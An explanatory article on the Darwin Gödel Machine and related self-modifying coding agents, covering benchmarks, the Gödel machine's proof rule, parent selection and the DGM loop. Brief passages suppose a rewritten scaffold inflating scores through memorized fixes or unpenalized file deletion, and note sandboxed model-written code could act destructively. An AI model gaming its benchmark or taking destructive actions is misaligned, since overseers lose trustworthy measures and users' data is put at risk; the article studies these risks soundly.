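# The Darwin Gödel Machine and archive-based evolution of coding agents

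## What are self-modifying coding agents, and how are they scored?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code to complete programming tasks. Since the agent is itself a program, it can also work on its own source code. A self-modifying coding agent does this repeatedly. It edits a copy of itself, the copy is scored on a set of test tasks, and one of the versions produced so far makes the next edit. The best-known such system is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI published in May 2025. The DGM scores each new version on programming benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks, and keeps every working version so that later ones can branch from it. Several successors appeared in 2025 and 2026.

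### One issue, from report to patch

A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the report as an example of a well-posed task. The report is a few lines long and consists of the code that triggers the crash and Python's error message that the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment". A coding agent working on this issue receives the report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. It then runs in a loop in which the language model picks an action, the surrounding program carries it out, and the output goes back to the model, which picks the next action.

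The DGM's initial agent has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. An attempt might go as follows. The user's code contains an import line that points to the file `sympy/core/sympify.py`, so the agent opens that file and searches for `kern`. It runs the user's code and gets the same crash. The error means that Python reached a line that uses `kern` before anything had given it a value, so the agent reads back through the function's branches to find the path that skips the assignment. It edits the file, runs the user's code again, and then runs SymPy's existing tests to check that the edit hasn't broken something else. When the model judges the work complete, the agent submits its changes as a patch, a list of lines to delete and add. The full record of commands, outputs and the model's reasoning is the agent's trajectory.

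### The frozen model and the scaffold

The agent in that attempt had two separable parts, a language model and the code around it. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) did not change while it worked. The code around it includes the prompts, the tools, any memory, and the logic of the loop. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this second part the scaffold and note that other writers call it the harness. The DGM's experiments rewrite only the scaffold and keep the model frozen.

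A scaffold can greatly affect how many tasks a model solves. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in one benchmark with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. But a scaffold cannot supply ability that the model lacks altogether. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a frozen DeepSeek model rewrite its own harness for a range of text-based games. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, a game of moderate difficulty, but did not rise on NLE, which was too hard for the model from the start.

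An agent's scaffold is a folder of source files, so rewriting it is a coding task. The agent can work on that folder exactly as it worked on SymPy, with a request such as "let the edit tool change one passage instead of overwriting the whole file" in place of the bug report. One such step is a self-modification, and the edited copy is a child agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on the idea that if self-modification is a kind of coding, a higher score on coding tasks should also indicate a greater ability to self-modify, so one measurement can be used for both.

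They describe this as a key assumption, and it is fair to question it. A bug report describes what is wrong, but an agent that sets out to improve itself must first work out what is worth changing, a skill that a benchmark of bug reports tests only indirectly. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, also make the difference between improving a program and improving the agent that writes it central to their definition. Repairing `kernS` changes SymPy but not the agent. To show that the agent has improved, one has to keep the change to its scaffold and test whether the agent does better on later work.

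### SWE-bench Verified

The `kernS` issue comes from SWE-bench, the benchmark that most of this research uses. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues describe how they built it in *SWE-bench* (2023). They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. Further filtering left 2,294 tasks.

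Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair, because the issue report was too vague to act on or the tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers rating each one, and discarded any task in which any of the three found a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of the sample. They drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. The developers judged that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

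The marking relies on tests that the agent never sees. When the original developers fixed an issue they also wrote tests for it, and these fall into two groups:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. For `kernS`, the test checks that the function turns the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` into the corresponding algebraic expression.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, and so catch a patch that breaks something unrelated.

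*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official scoring procedure, which applies the agent's patch and the developers' test changes to the old version of the project, then runs both groups of tests. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

A patch that passes the tests may still not be good enough for the project to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed patches that the automatic grader had marked correct, and they would have rejected many of them.

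By late 2026, SWE-bench Verified was less trusted as a benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February, and in November Epoch AI's page on it, *SWE-bench Verified*, carried the label "Flawed". OpenAI's engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models failed to solve reliably, and found material faults in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). For example, one task's tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue report. These roughly 82 faulty tasks are about a sixth of the benchmark, more than the 5 to 10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated earlier. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could recite some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*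 after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

Memorized fixes distort comparisons between self-modifying agents less than comparisons between models. A base agent and its descendants run on the same frozen model, so they all have access to the same memorized fixes. A rewritten scaffold could still score higher by helping the model recall those fixes more effectively, and the benchmark score alone would not be enough to detect this.

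### Polyglot, pass@1 and pass@2

Zhang and colleagues chose the second benchmark, Polyglot, partly because models are less likely to have trained on it. Paul Gauthier assembled it to test Aider, the coding agent he developed. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, it consists of 225 difficult exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Each task supplies instructions and one or more files to complete. The solution must keep the existing function names, since the tests refer to them, and may use only standard libraries. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a solution from scratch in one file, whereas SWE-bench tasks can require edits across several files of a large project.

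Polyglot's public leaderboard allows two attempts. If the first fails, the model sees the test errors and tries again, and the leaderboard reports the percentage solved after the second attempt, or pass@2. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1, the percentage solved at the first attempt, with no sight of the test results. The gap can be large. Suppose an agent solves 70 of the 225 exercises outright and 20 more after reading the errors: its pass@1 is 31% and its pass@2 is 40%. A DGM score therefore cannot go directly beside a leaderboard score. (In much other work pass@2 means something else again, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds.)

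### Four precursors

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best. Since the improver is also code, they had it improve itself. The first round is written I₁ = I₀(û, I₀, L), where I₀ is the original improver, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how well it does on average over a set of algorithmic problems. I₁ then improves itself in the same way, and so on. The language model, the scoring functions and the problems stay fixed, which is why Zelikman and colleagues decline to call the method full recursive self-improvement. Average performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 and fell with two weaker models. They also caution that an improver that does better on the problems need not be better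 at improving itself, and the same doubt applies to the DGM's key assumption.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a "meta agent" that writes new agents, each as a single Python function inside a framework of under 100 lines. The meta agent checks each design for novelty, tests it, and adds it with its score to a collection that it consults before writing the next one. The meta agent itself never changes, so the agents it designs don't make it a better designer. Keeping earlier designs proved useful in a run on visual logic puzzles, where the best agent had an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well when it first appeared. Researchers use the term "stepping stones" for modest designs that lead to better ones.

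*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes the fixed designer by letting the agent read and overwrite its own functions in memory as it runs, including the functions that decide what to rewrite. The model, the goal and the function that scores performance come from outside and stay fixed. With GPT-3.5 solving a set of mathematics problems, the agent scored 64.2%, compared with 53.4% for the ADAS method. The tests covered reading comprehension, mathematics and general reasoning, so a gain on them is weak evidence that the agent has become better at editing code.

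That gap closes in the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) of April 2025, which is the DGM's nearest relative. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started from a fairly elaborate agent, with sub-agents and an overseer that watches for loops, and let it edit its entire Python codebase. The model weights, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing the next agent stay fixed. After each round the best version so far becomes the one that makes the next edit, where "best" takes in speed and expense:

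U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / 10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300)

Cost is capped at $10 per problem and time at 300 seconds. An agent that runs out of time loses half its total. Under these weights, an instant, free failure earns 0.5, as much as a correct answer that uses nearly all the money and time. Over 15 rounds, SICA's success rate on a fixed sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

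### Archive, lineage and greedy selection

The stored collection of agents that a run has produced is its archive. Since every agent except the first has a parent, the archive forms a tree. Here is an invented one, with each agent's benchmark score:

```
A (20%)
└── B (28%)
    ├── C (26%)
    │   └── E (34%)
    └── D (27%)
```

A is the base agent, the simple human-written program that the run starts from. It produced B by editing a copy of itself, and B later produced C and D. An agent's lineage is its chain of ancestors, so E's lineage is A, B, and C.

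Greedy selection, or hill-climbing, means always modifying the agent with the best score so far. In this tree, a greedy run would modify A to produce B, then modify B to produce C. Because C scores below B, the run would return to B and produce D. D also scores below B, so the run would return to B again. It would never modify C, so it would never produce E, the best agent in the tree.

Keeping an archive does not by itself prevent this. SICA keeps one, and its agents look through old versions and their results for ideas, but each new version starts from the best one so far. The DGM gives every agent in its archive some chance of being the next parent. Zhang and colleagues are betting that agents like C are common enough to justify the effort spent on weak agents whose descendants never improve.

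## How does testing replace the Gödel machine's proofs?

The DGM is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the design in detail in *Gödel Machines* (2003), and the 2007 book chapter version, which Zhang and colleagues cite, keeps the same rule. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

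### The machine and its axioms

A Gödel machine has a single life of T time steps, during which it acts in an environment and collects rewards. Its software starts with two parts. A problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, deals with the environment. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for a program that would rewrite the software, together with a proof that running this program would pay. Schmidhuber calls the program *switchprog*. Whether it pays depends on a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

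u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T)], given s and Env

Here s is the machine's entire state, including its software, and Env is the state of the environment. Searching for proofs takes computing time that the machine could otherwise use to earn reward, so u already accounts for the time the search takes.

The proofs start from axioms that the designers write into the machine at the beginning:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
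- Environment axioms cover what the designers know about how the world reacts, which may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions.
- Reward and utility axioms define the goal. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Initial-state axioms give the machine's own starting code.

The list ends with the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. Software can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own source code. The searcher can change a proof only through six instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, and none of them can introduce an invalid step.

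### The target theorem

The search succeeds when a proof ends in a line of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit in the machine's memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, *switchprog* takes over and can rewrite the software. If it is 0, the current software and the search for proofs both continue. The inequality therefore compares switching now with continuing to search, which is a harder test than comparing the new code with the old.

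Suppose that the machine would earn 100 units of reward if its software never changed, and that the searcher has found a rewrite worth 110 that would delete the searcher. Continuing the search has an expected value of 125, because a better rewrite will probably turn up soon. A greedy machine would adopt the rewrite worth 110, but a Gödel machine would not, because the target theorem, which states that the rewrite is worth more than continuing the search, is false.

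Schmidhuber proves that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that executing it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later. The proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the result depends on how accurately they describe the world. The proof also does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve, because the machine must ignore any rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

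The searcher is part of the software that the axioms describe, so the machine can prove things about the searcher and replace it. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. Making the edit takes a negligible part of the machine's life, so it may be easy to prove the edit worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making it or not. In a world where the best strategy is to press a lever forever, the machine might delete the searcher. Both sides of the target theorem already include the effects of all later rewrites, so no second program has to supervise these changes.

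Replacing the searcher is harder to justify than this example suggests. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a very similar design. Before installing a slightly altered searcher, the machine must prove that whatever the new searcher proves will be true. If both searchers use the same formal system, the machine has to prove within that system that the system is reliable. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's result, rules this out for any consistent system of the relevant kind. The simplest way around the problem is to give each new version a slightly weaker system than the last, but then a machine that starts seven levels above the weakest system can justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more promising method that allows an unlimited series of rewrites for some kinds of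 goal.

### Why language-model agents resist proof

Ten years after the first report on the Gödel machine, Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group, was still working on an implementation. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described a finished programming system in which running code could inspect and change itself at almost any moment. The remaining work was to describe the system's behaviour in a form that proofs could use, and Steunebrink listed Löb's theorem among the possible obstacles.

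A coding agent built on a language model adds a more ordinary difficulty, because a change that seems obviously helpful may not help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool that runs a project's tests, which may confuse the agent when it works with a setup other than the one the tool was designed for. The tool might list failures clearly on one project but return an error unrelated to the bug on another that starts its tests with a different command. The model might then spend its remaining steps trying to fix that error.

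To prove a target theorem for adding this tool, the machine would need to derive how the model will respond to the tool's output on unseen tasks. A frozen model is a fixed calculation, so in principle its weights could go into the axioms, but the DGM's agents use models through commercial services, without access to the weights. Even with access, nobody has a workable way to prove from billions of weights that the model will fix more bugs with the tool than without it. Ordinary methods might be able to prove that a rewrite is safe if it makes the scaffold faster and leaves everything the model reads identical. But most useful changes to a scaffold alter what the model reads or does next.

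Randomness alone does not rule out proofs, because Schmidhuber's axioms allow for probabilities and the utility function is an expected value. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise see no conflict between formal reasoning and an uncertain world. They argue that the practical difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof.

### A score for a proof, an archive for a single program

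The DGM replaces the Gödel machine's axioms and proof searcher with testing. It runs each new agent on benchmark tasks and uses the score as evidence of the agent's worth. It also keeps an archive of agents, whereas the Gödel machine has one current program.

Schmidhuber avoided testing because the value of a behaviour in a single life depends on everything that follows, so fully testing one program would use up the whole life. Coding benchmarks don't have this problem, because every task starts from a clean copy of the project. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a successor to the DGM co-written by Schmidhuber, explicitly assumes that trials can be repeated. Steunebrink had also pointed out in 2013 that a program that modifies itself in place may be unable to undo a bad change. The DGM edits a copy of the parent agent instead, so a bad rewrite wastes the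 resources used to produce and test it but leaves the parent intact. When trials can be repeated and the parent is preserved, there is much less reason to demand proof in advance.

Unlike a target theorem, a benchmark score does not compare a switch with everything the search might find later. Zhang and colleagues accept that a search guided by scores can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, as the greedy run in the earlier example did at agent B. They keep old agents available in an archive, which partly addresses this problem. A child can enter the archive without beating its parent, as long as it runs and can still edit code. Its score then affects how often it becomes a parent.

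### What a test cannot guarantee

A program can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong on other inputs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example with two rules about binary numbers. One returns "yes" if exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and the other returns "yes" if the third digit from the end is 1. The rules agree on 3, 5 and 6 but disagree on 1, so someone who tested only 3, 5 and 6 could not tell which rule a program had learned.

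Scores are also noisy, since a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The DGM uses 60 tasks to score SWE-bench agents that pass a first check. If two equally good agents each had a 40% chance of solving each task, their scores would differ by at least 10 percentage points in about three comparisons out of ten. Picking the best of many agents makes scores less reliable still, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The DGM's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. An easier sample is a less likely explanation for this gap than luck, because the base agent scored about 14% on both.

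Two groups have measured how often noisy test results lead a system that keeps only one current version to accept bad changes. Wu and colleagues simulated the choice of settings for a numerical calculation, where they could compute the true value of every setting. When a quick comparison on eight tasks decided each change, 76.5% of runs at one accuracy requirement included at least one accepted change that was no improvement. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let agents rewrite their own scaffolds for question-answering and programming tasks. When every update that scored higher on a fixed set of validation tasks was accepted, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates made the agent worse. Using a statistical test that required stronger evidence cut this to 2.78%, and the agents also finished with larger gains. Gao and colleagues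 attribute such errors partly to small samples and partly to reusing the same tasks, which favours updates that happen to suit those tasks.

The figures do not apply directly to the DGM, which has no such gate and can return to an older agent after a mistake. Noise instead gives agents that scored well by luck more chances to reproduce, and it inflates the final winner's score.

Wu and colleagues propose a compromise between proof and plain testing. Their system sets a total error allowance δ for the whole run and divides it among the tests, for example by giving the k-th test δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ at 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 0.83%, and the third 0.42%. The allowances for all the tests add up to no more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement stays within that limit, provided the samples meet the test's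 assumptions. Later changes therefore need more evidence, and some good ones will be rejected. The guarantee covers only the comparison between a new version and the current one on a chosen measure, not the Gödel machine's comparison with everything the search might find later.

Choosing what to measure is a separate problem that more testing does not solve. The Gödel machine maximizes its stated goal and may change that goal only if it can prove that the change is better by the old goal. The DGM's score covers only part of what its designers want. A scaffold that deletes files without checking might score as well as a careful one if no benchmark task penalizes the deletion. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness, repeated self-modification could amplify the resulting faults with each generation.

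### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

Without proofs, the DGM relies heavily on the assumption that agents with higher coding scores are also better at rewriting agents. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a later extension of the DGM, also says that the original's recursive improvement depends on this link between the two abilities.

There is good reason to expect some connection between an agent's benchmark performance and its ability to modify itself. When the DGM picks a parent, that agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature. It then receives the proposal as a problem statement, so a more precise editing tool should help it implement the feature as much as it helps with SymPy tasks.

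Choosing what to improve remains the weak point, and the Polyglot experiments have a second one, which Zhang and colleagues' test-runner example illustrates. OpenAI's o3-mini powered the agents during testing, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered them during self-modification. If a tool's value depends on the model that uses it, a score obtained with o3-mini is only indirect evidence of how well the same scaffold will work with Claude.

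A score also misses effects that appear only in later generations. Splitting a tangled source file into clear modules might leave the score unchanged but make every later edit easier. An edit that adds many special cases might gain a few points now while making the code harder to change. A target theorem would take both effects into account. Wang and colleagues report a mismatch in practice between an agent's score and its long-run potential.

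Zhang and colleagues only assume a connection between an agent's score and its skill as an editor, but Sakana AI's announcement of the work, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents it as a finding. The most relevant result is a control run in which the base agent made all the edits, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents, as a group, were better editors than the base agent. It doesn't establish that higher-scoring evolved agents are better editors than lower-scoring ones, which the DGM relies on when it favours high scorers as parents.

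### How much of the Gödel machine remains?

Like the Gödel machine, the DGM is self-referential. An agent can change the code it uses to make changes, and no separate, permanently fixed designer writes the new agents. The DGM also judges rewrites against a goal set from outside, as the Gödel machine does. However, the Gödel machine's optimality claim does not apply to the DGM, and more testing would not change that, because Schmidhuber's argument requires all of the software to be modifiable. The DGM's agents cannot rewrite the process that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

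The DGM's method is closer to Schmidhuber's earlier work. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues built learners that modified their own learning rules under the "success-story algorithm". At intervals, the algorithm checked whether reward had come in faster since each surviving change, and undid any that failed. Schmidhuber later considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method only measured the usefulness of past changes. The DGM also relies on measurement, but a language model proposes its changes, and its archive lets it build on versions that a success-story learner would have undone.

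Wang and colleagues later proved that, under simplified conditions, exact knowledge of clade-metaproductivity (the expected quality of the best agent among a given agent and its descendants) would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. The DGM does not estimate this quantity, and instead favours parents that have high scores themselves and few children so far.

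## How does a Darwin Gödel Machine run work?

In Zhang and colleagues' released code, the file `DGM_outer.py` runs the search. It chooses the parents, starts each self-modification, tests the children and maintains the archive. The base agent is a separate program, `coding_agent.py`, with its tools in a separate folder. Self-modification changes the agent's files but not `DGM_outer.py`. A later system made parts of the search editable too.

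### The base agent

The base agent is a small program. Its main function, `forward()`, builds one prompt and passes it to the language model, which works through the same cycle of actions and outputs as in the SymPy example. The prompt contains the location of the project's folder, a description of the problem, and instructions for running the project's tests. The attempt ends when the model stops. The base agent doesn't check whether the model has changed any source files, and it never tries again.

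The model has two tools:

- The Bash tool runs commands in a Linux shell. The shell has no internet access, but the model can install common Linux and Python packages from a local copy.
- The editor has three commands. `view` lists a folder or shows a whole file with line numbers, `create` makes a new file, and `edit` overwrites an existing file with new text.

To change one line of a 1,000-line file with `edit`, the model has to write out all 1,000 lines, and any mistake in the other 999 becomes part of the patch. The editor also cuts off long output, so the model may not have seen all the text it needs to reproduce. The model can avoid both problems by using the shell. The Bash tool's description suggests a command for reading lines 10 to 25 of a file, and a model that knows Linux can also make small edits from the shell. A better editor would therefore let the model do little that it couldn't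 do already, but it could make careful editing much easier.

### The loop

The outer program first tests the base agent and puts it in the archive with its score. It then repeats these steps:

```
archive = {(base agent, its score)}

until the run has produced 80 children:
    draw k parents from the archive, by weight
    for each parent:
        issue = o1's diagnosis of a task the parent failed
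        child = copy of the parent, edited by the parent
                to resolve the issue
        score = result of testing the child
        if the child runs and can still edit code:
            add (child, score) to the archive
```

The pseudocode in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows a parent modifying itself, with no separate line for the diagnosis. *Hyperagents* restates the algorithm and adds the missing step, in which a fixed procedure writes the instruction that the parent will carry out.

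### Choosing a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight, w = s × h, where

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + number of working children)

Each agent in the archive has a weight, which is the product of two factors, s and h. The first, s, depends on the agent's score, a fraction between 0 and 1. It rises with the score along an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 at a score of 0.5. The second, h, starts at 1 and falls to a half after the agent has one working child, a third after two, and so on. A working child is one that can still edit code. The program divides the agent's weight by the total for the whole archive to get the agent's chance of selection in one draw.

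An agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Once it has one working child, its weight drops to 0.06, and the stronger agent becomes more likely to be chosen.

The same arithmetic shows how the DGM could escape from the invented archive in which greedy selection got stuck at agent B. With A, B, C and D in the archive, the weights would be:

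| Agent | Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Chance in one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 1/2 | 0.024 | 10% |
| B | 28% | 2 | 0.100 | 1/3 | 0.033 | 14% |
| C | 26% | 0 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.083 | 36% |
| D | 27% | 0 | 0.091 | 1 | 0.091 | 39% |

The DGM would pick C, the parent of the best agent, E, in more than a third of draws, while a greedy run would never pick it. With two draws, as in the SWE-bench experiments, the chance of picking C at least once is 59%. The program draws with replacement, so it can pick the same agent twice and get two children from it. Only agents with a perfect score are ineligible.

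The same gain in score affects selection much more at low scores than at high ones. Improving from 20% to 30% multiplies s by 2.5, but improving from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.03. The rule therefore suits runs whose agents mostly score below 50%, but it would barely distinguish good agents from very good ones. *Hyperagents* uses nearly the same formula but replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores so far. If that average were 88%, improving from 80% to 90% would multiply s by about 1.8.

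The steepness at low scores also magnifies luck. Suppose an agent that solves 30% of tasks on average happens to solve 24 out of 60 instead of the expected 18. It scores 40%, and s rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The second factor limits this effect, because after two working children the lucky agent's weight falls to 0.09, below the 0.12 of a childless agent with an accurate score of 30%.

The term h, which Zhang and colleagues misleadingly call a "novelty bonus", depends only on how many working children an agent has, and it steers the search towards agents with few. The formula never compares one agent's code or behaviour with another's, so two agents with almost identical scaffolds each get the full bonus if neither has a working child. Even an agent with a unique design loses four-fifths of its bonus once it has four working children. ADAS, by contrast, did check its designs for novelty. The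 rule for h was inspired by Go-Explore, a 2019 algorithm for hard video games that kept an archive of the situations it had reached and was more likely to return to those it had seldom visited.

Only working children count, so failed self-modifications don't change an agent's weight. A 50% agent whose first five children are all broken still has a weight of 0.5, five times that of the 50% agent with four working children. This gives an unlucky parent more chances, but it also means the search can make many attempts to modify an agent whose code is particularly hard to change safely.

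### Diagnosing a failed task

Once the outer program has chosen a parent, it takes a task that the parent failed and sends the details to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompt contains:

- the parent's source code, with the researchers' notes on how the files fit together;
- the issue, the log of the parent's attempt, and the patch that it submitted;
- the test results and the hidden tests themselves.

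Suppose the parent failed the `kernS` task because it overwrote `sympify.py` and accidentally dropped a few lines from an unrelated function. The prompt requires o1 to answer in five parts. In the first three, it would summarize the attempt and what went wrong, list possible improvements to the agent, and choose one, such as an editor command that replaces a single passage. In the fourth, it would suggest how to implement the choice, preferably by extending an existing tool. In the fifth, it would write the request as a GitHub issue, clear enough for an engineer who has only the issue and the code. The parent receives the last two parts.

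The improvement must be useful for any project. A tool that checks SymPy's expression parser might have caught the error, but it would break this rule. The rule pushes o1 to address a general weakness rather than the single failure, but one failure is weak evidence of how common that weakness is. For example, an agent might lose lines from a file in one task out of a hundred and misread the issue in thirty. If o1 diagnoses the task with the lost lines, it has no evidence that misreading issues is the more urgent problem.

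The researchers also put a lot of advice in the prompt. For example, they tell o1 not to propose a workflow that forces the agent to use a particular tool, because the agent already chooses tools well. They also forbid loops that could run forever, because the agent might get stuck. For Polyglot, they add detailed warnings about the format in which an agent describes its tools to the model. This advice does not change during a run. *Hyperagents* describes the step as handcrafted and argues that it limits how far the DGM can improve itself.

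According to the appendix of the DGM paper, a separate model, o1, uses a fixed prompt to analyze each parent's benchmark evaluation logs and propose the next feature. The main text suggests that the parent does this itself, saying that it "analyzes its own benchmark evaluation logs". Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. They see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself, but the agents in these experiments did not do this.

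This makes the DGM's self-improvement narrower than the main text suggests. An agent can become better at carrying out a change, and its descendants will benefit, but it cannot become better at deciding which change to make, because o1 makes that decision the same way throughout the run. If o1 consistently overlooks some kind of weakness, evolving the scaffolds will not correct that.

On the other hand, the division of labour makes it easier to accept the DGM's key assumption that a coding score measures the ability to self-modify. One objection was that bug reports don't test the ability to find worthwhile improvements. Since o1 finds the improvements, the parent only has to implement a written request in an existing codebase, which is close to what SWE-bench measures. Polyglot is a poorer match because its tasks mostly involve a single file.

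### The parent edits its own code

The parent now carries out o1's request on a copy of its own folder, much as it would fix a bug in SymPy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), Anthropic's October 2024 version of the model, powers the agent during this step. The parent uses its own tools and workflow, including any improvements it inherited.

One edit from the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent gives a sense of scale. The agent that made it had an editor which could show only whole files, and it added an option called `view_range` to show part of a file. The edit did the following:

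- It rewrote the tool's description, which is how the language model learns what a tool can do. The old text stated that partial viewing was impossible, and the new text explained the option.
- It added a function that reads the requested lines and keeps their original line numbers. An end value of −1 means "to the end of the file".
- It returned an error for impossible requests, such as a range that ends before it starts.
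- It created a 54-line test file. One test asks for lines 2 to 4 of a five-line file and checks that lines 1 and 5 do not appear.

The editor's source file grew from 155 lines to 212. The parent's own `edit` command could only overwrite a file, so using it for this change meant writing out all 212 lines. A later edit in the same lineage replaced `edit` with a command that replaces one passage, if that passage occurs exactly once in the file. Agents further down the lineage could then use the new command on benchmark tasks and on their own source code. In practice, self-reference in the DGM means that an agent can use its editor to change the editor itself.

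In the `view_range` code, the agent used the settings `minItems` and `maxItems` in the tool's description to require exactly two line numbers. The Polyglot prompt forbids both settings. The human-written prompt needs such warnings because a scaffold that looks valid can contain details that one experiment allows and another does not.

### Testing the child

The child then attempts benchmark tasks. The first ten check whether it can still edit code, and children that do well enough go on to larger batches. For SWE-bench, testing again uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Self-modification and testing run in isolated environments with strict time limits. Zhang and colleagues warn that their released code executes untrusted, model-written programs, which could behave destructively even without malicious intent.

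To enter the archive, a child only has to run and still be able to edit code. Many fail, and the outer program discards them. In the SWE-bench experiment, 51.3% of the generated agents, or about 41 out of 80, could still edit code. A single mistake can break a child, since an agent whose editor crashes on every call may be unable to solve tasks or modify itself.

A child does not have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Suppose a parent scores 28% and has no working children, which gives it a weight of 0.100. If it produces a child that scores only 22%, the child enters the archive with a weight of 0.057 and the parent's weight falls to 0.050. The worse agent is now more likely than its parent to be selected as the next parent. The search may waste several attempts on the child's descendants if its low score reflects a bad change, but those attempts may also reveal that the child is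 a stepping stone to better agents or merely had bad luck in testing.

Once added, agents stay in the archive permanently, so each new agent slightly reduces the others' chance of selection. Zhang and colleagues also treat the archive as a safety measure because it keeps a history of code changes, so people can trace how an agent acquired a feature.

### The settings of the published runs

Zhang and colleagues used these settings for the main experiments:

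| Setting | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 80 | 80 |
| Parents at a time | 2 | 4 |
| Model for diagnosis | o1 | o1 |
| Model for self-modification | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| Model during testing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o3-mini |

The paper uses "iteration" in two senses. In the main text, an iteration produces one new agent, and two or four iterations run in parallel. In the appendix, an iteration is a round that starts with two or four parents. By the main text's definition, which the pseudocode above follows, a run produces 80 new agents, in 40 rounds of two on SWE-bench or 20 rounds of four on Polyglot.

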